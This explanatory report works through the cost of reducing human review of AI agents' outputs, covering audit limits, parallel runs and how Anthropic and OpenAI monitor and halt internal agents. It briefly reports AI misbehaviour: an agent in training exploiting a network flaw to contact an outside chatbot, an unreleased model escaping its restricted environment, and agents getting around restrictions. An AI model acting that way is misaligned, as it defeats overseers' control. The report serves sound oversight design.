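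A company that adds automated checks and cuts human review at the same time can't tell which change caused which effect. Suppose the checks stop 120 of the 300 errors, such as wrong calculations. Reviewers who still read everything would catch 108 of the other 180, and 72 would escape. A fair test of reduced review compares the number of errors that escape under it with those 72. Comparing that number with the 120 that escaped before the company added the checks would credit the cut in review with an improvement that came from the checks.

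The company can also test a proposed check on known errors that earlier checks missed. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports such a test of the automated Claude reviewer that now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain because the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. The published result does not include how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

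### What the cut costs

Under the new policy, people review 2,000 outputs selected under the company's rules, either because the stakes are high or because a check found a possible problem. They also review 240 chosen at random from the rest. Each review takes 20 minutes instead of 12, for a total of about 750 hours. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 75%, the result depends mainly on how many of the remaining 180 errors are among the 2,000 selected outputs.

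| Policy | Review hours | Errors that programs stop | Errors that people catch | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, no automated checks | 2,000 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Full review with automated checks | 2,000 | 120 | 108 | 72 |
| Selected outputs contain 110 errors | 750 | 120 | 84 | 96 |
| Selected outputs contain 60 errors | 750 | 120 | 48 | 132 |

The cut lets 96 errors through, a third more than the fair baseline of 72. A manager who compared 96 with 120 instead would report a fifth fewer errors for little more than a third of the hours. In the last row, more errors get through than before the company added any automated checks.

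The selected fifth of the work would have to contain about 143 of the 180 errors, or 79%, to match the baseline. The 75% catch rate is also an assumption. If longer reviews don't help and reviewers still catch 60%, about 113 errors escape in the better case.

At $60 an hour for review, the cut saves about $75,000 a month. It lets through 24 more errors than the baseline in the better case and 60 more in the worse case. If all errors cost the same, the cut saves money overall when each one costs less than about $3,100 in the better case or $1,250 in the worse case.

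Errors rarely all cost the same, however. Suppose again that 500 outputs are large payments, where an error costs $20,000, and that an error elsewhere costs $200. If the programs work equally well on everything, nine of the 180 errors are in payments. Full review would miss three or four of these, and the month's losses would average about $86,000. If the new policy selects every large payment, reviewers miss only two or three, and losses fall to about $64,000 in the better case and $71,000 in the worse, even though more errors escape overall. Losses fall because reviewers read the payments more carefully. With a catch rate of 60%, losses in the better case would be about $94,000.

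### Running the policy without acting on it

During a parallel run, full review continues and reviewers don't see which outputs the new policy would select, as in the March 2026 screening trial. Reviewers catch about 108 errors in a month. About 66 of these should be in the selected outputs if those outputs contain 110 of the 180 errors, and about 36 if they contain only 60. Chance would usually change these counts by no more than about ten, so the company can tell the two cases apart before it cuts any review.

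The comparison covers only errors that reviewers catch. If the policy would skip outputs with subtle errors that reviewers also miss, it will look better than it is. Auditors should therefore thoroughly examine a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and the policy would skip.

The run also doesn't show whether more time helps. To find out, the company could plant errors in the selected outputs and give reviewers 20 minutes for a random half of the outputs and 12 for the rest. If it changes its selection rules after seeing the results, it has to test the revised rules on new outputs, as the READY study chose thresholds on one set of cases and tested them on another.

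### Starting where errors do least harm

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of actions at a time. Evidence about one class doesn't carry over to another, and some actions always need approval. The company might begin with expense claims, since a misfiled claim is easy to correct. Good results would be a reason to review fewer expense claims, but not to stop checking refunds. The company would keep reviewing large payments however well the agent handled other actions.

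Within each group, the company could first stop reviewing a random half of the outputs and compare the error rates found in audits of both halves. If errors rise in both, the work or the agents have probably changed. If they rise only in the unreviewed half, the cut in review is the likely cause.

Collecting enough evidence to cut review takes longer for small groups of outputs. If a group has 400 outputs a month and auditors examine 50, it takes six months to collect the 299 error-free cases needed to claim an error rate under 1%. The agent's model may well change before then, so there may never be enough evidence to cut review for a small group in which errors are serious.

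### Limits that restore review

The company should set its limits before it first cuts human review, because afterwards the people who have gained time will have a reason to explain away a bad month. The limits below fit the running example, and another company would need its own.

| What the company watches | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from an unread output | One case | People review everything in that group from the same day |
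| Errors in the monthly random audit | Five or more in 240 | Full review returns for the groups affected |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Fewer than 65 in 100 | Each reviewer gets fewer cases until the cause is clear |
| Share of outputs the policy selects | Below 15% or above 25% | The company repeats the parallel run |
| Automated checks that failed or never ran | Any | The outputs concerned go to a person |
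| Selected outputs waiting for review | More than 200 | Agents start no new work in that group |

The random audit detects a collapse much better than a slow decline. Suppose the policy was meant to select 110 of the 180 errors but selects only 60. The error rate in the unread work rises from 0.9% to about 1.5%, and an audit of 240 outputs has only a 14% chance of reaching the limit of five errors. After six months, there is a 40% chance that no audit has reached the limit, while 36 extra errors have escaped each month. If the error rate jumped to 5%, though, the audit would reach the limit in about 19 months out of 20. When nothing has gone wrong, it would raise a false alarm about once every three and a half years.

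The company could repeat the parallel run for one week every quarter to detect a smaller decline. Reviewing everything that week would take about 300 of the more than 3,700 hours the cut saves each quarter. Reviewers would catch about 27 errors, and the share of those errors in selected outputs would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

People also have to agree on whether a limit has been crossed. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI, examined Anthropic's account of the risks of automating its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A count such as five errors in 240 leaves less room for dispute, provided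 the company has written down what qualifies as an error and who decides.

Restoring review for future work doesn't correct what people have already accepted. If a limit is reached after three months, about 23,000 outputs will have gone unread, and reviewing them all at 12 minutes each would take 4,600 hours. The company would have to start with the groups where errors would do the most damage and with outputs that share the faulty template or assumption.

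Full review also takes 1,250 more hours a month than the 750 the company now spends. Without those extra hours, reviewers can read only about 3,700 outputs a month at 12 minutes each. The company would then have to limit its agents to that many outputs, because reviewers told to hurry would not fully review each one.

### Testing again after a change

Results from the parallel run apply to the model, tools and tasks that the company tested. A new model's stated confidence may follow a different pattern, so the old rules may select the wrong outputs. An agent that gains permission to issue refunds can do harm that could not have shown up in earlier audits. A change to the AI reviewer or the agent's standing instructions can matter as much as a change to the agent.

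OpenAI tests some of this before employees can use a new model outside its research environment. It replays records of past work by its coding agent Codex to see how the new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company in the example could similarly give a new model last month's tasks in a closed copy of its systems and compare the results with outputs that auditors have already checked.

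A replay can't show how the model will handle new kinds of request. After a change of model, the company should therefore return to full review in each group until a new parallel run meets the original standard. For a small change to the instructions, a set of planted errors and a week's parallel run may be enough. The company can't take these steps in time if a supplier replaces the model without notice, so the contract should require either a fixed version or advance warning of changes.

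### How Anthropic and OpenAI oversee their own agents

AI companies have far more agent work to oversee than the company in the example. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. The oversight measurements include the share of actions that pass through a monitor, how quickly someone reviews a case, and how often the monitor blocks an action.

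PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitors covered 100% of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* adds that agents made more than a billion decisions that month and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

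That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions and about 220 human reviews in the month, so people reviewed at most about one in a hundred of the blocked decisions. 杨 points out that the share of decisions blocked is not the share that were errors or dangerous. The 21,000 could be nearly all of the dangerous decisions, or half of them, or mostly harmless ones that the monitor misjudged. Full coverage means that a monitor saw every action, but Anthropic would have to publish a catch rate to show how many bad ones the monitor recognised.

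OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a staged system for the company's models, which start in research, then go to employees for everyday work, and finally to customers. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave as intended. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI watches particularly for leaks of confidential data.

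OpenAI can stop the output of a research model within 35 seconds of a halt order. The halt happens in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. For OpenAI's most advanced models, output also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. Any company can apply the same principle by holding outputs when an AI reviewer is down.

An incident on 20 September suggests that deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. An agent in training used a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. The company in the example could likewise decide which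 alarms should stop an agent before anyone investigates.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It had already tightened its controls once that summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. In both cases, OpenAI added checks and also stopped the work itself.

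A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues training a frontier model by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as a goal to build towards, because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to analyse.

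A company might need only one page to justify cutting review. The page could state that fewer than 1% of unread expense claims contain a serious error, that auditors found none in the 300 they checked, and that the result applies to one model and one type of claim. It would also list the limits that would end the reduced review. When the model changes, anyone reading the page can see that the evidence no longer applies.

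### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders still have to take most of these figures on trust. PyTorchKR explains that to check Anthropic's oversight, they would need the monitors' detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour and independent attempts to evade the monitors. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

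Giving an outside reviewer access to evidence doesn't guarantee that readers will see it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. That is better than relying on the company's word alone, but readers can't tell whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

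*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help fill these gaps. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Agents that write code faster can widen the gap by creating more to check. They can also free people's time for checking, but a company may spend that time on something else. The table adapts five of the metrics to the company in the example.

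| Metric | What the company would record | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Large payments and contracts that agents decide | Among the easiest to start with |
| How people spend their time | Hours spent checking and hours spent on other work | Among the easiest to start with |
| Permission lists | What each agent can read, change or spend | Among the easiest to start with |
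| Subversion incidents | Cases in which an agent got around a restriction | Somewhat more |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Errors found later in accepted work, and why people missed them | The most |

Only the last of these metrics directly measures the errors that get past review, and it takes the most work. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If agents make more of the high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in accepted work, the company has a stronger reason to restore review than either change alone would give it. If a figure is commercially sensitive, the company could share it only with auditors or a government.

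### Limiting the volume of work

If the agents' output triples to 30,000 and the policy still selects a fifth of it, reviewers would have 6,240 cases a month. With 750 hours available, they could spend only seven minutes on each case. If they kept spending 20 minutes, they would fall 4,000 cases further behind every month. Selecting fewer cases would shorten the queue but leave more errors in unread work. If the company can't add reviewers, it has to limit how much its agents produce.

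Some large AI conferences have tried this kind of limit by capping how many papers each author may submit. A cap doesn't affect anyone who submits only one paper, and it doesn't limit how many people submit. Suppose 100 people would each have submitted eight papers. A cap of five removes 300 of the 800, but if 400 newcomers then submit one paper each, the conference has 900 to review.

A company would have the same problem if it limited each employee to ten agents while more employees started using them. A limit on unreviewed work controls the total directly. Reviewers in the example can handle about 107 cases a day, so a limit of 200 waiting cases would pause new work when they are about two days behind. Fortin similarly advises individuals to start nothing new until they have caught up with finished work. A company would need to exempt urgent tasks and stop teams from splitting or relabelling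 work to avoid the limit.

Before an agent's output goes to review, the company can also ask the employee who requested it to explain in a few sentences what it does and how they checked it. This would discourage people from submitting work they haven't looked at, and give the reviewer claims to test. The employee would have to write the explanation without the agent's help, or it would show very little about whether they had checked the work.

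### Who is responsible, and how reviewers stay competent

In the better case of the example, about 28 of the 96 escaped errors are in outputs that a reviewer read, and about 68 are in outputs that nobody read. The person who approved the policy is responsible for those 68, not the reviewers, and the company should name that person for each group of work before it cuts review.

Jarmak argues that a company should assign responsibility only where a person has control. A reviewer has no control if the agent can carry on despite their objection. The company can test whether reviewers have control by having them reject a few harmless trial outputs and confirming that the system holds those outputs back. Anyone who can restore full review should not have a bonus or target that depends on the agents' output. Other employees also need a way to raise concerns. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose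 that the company disclose an incident publicly, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides.

Reviewers may also lose skill when agents do most of the work, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise. The 240 random cases help a little because reviewers still see ordinary work, and planted errors would show who needs practice.

The company can also choose how to divide the remaining 750 hours of review a month. Five people working full time could do this, but the company would then have too few trained reviewers if it had to restore full review, which takes about 13 people. If 13 people shared the hours instead, each would review for about 58 hours a month and do other work the rest of the time. They would switch between tasks more often, and nobody has tested whether 58 hours a month is enough to maintain a reviewer's skill.
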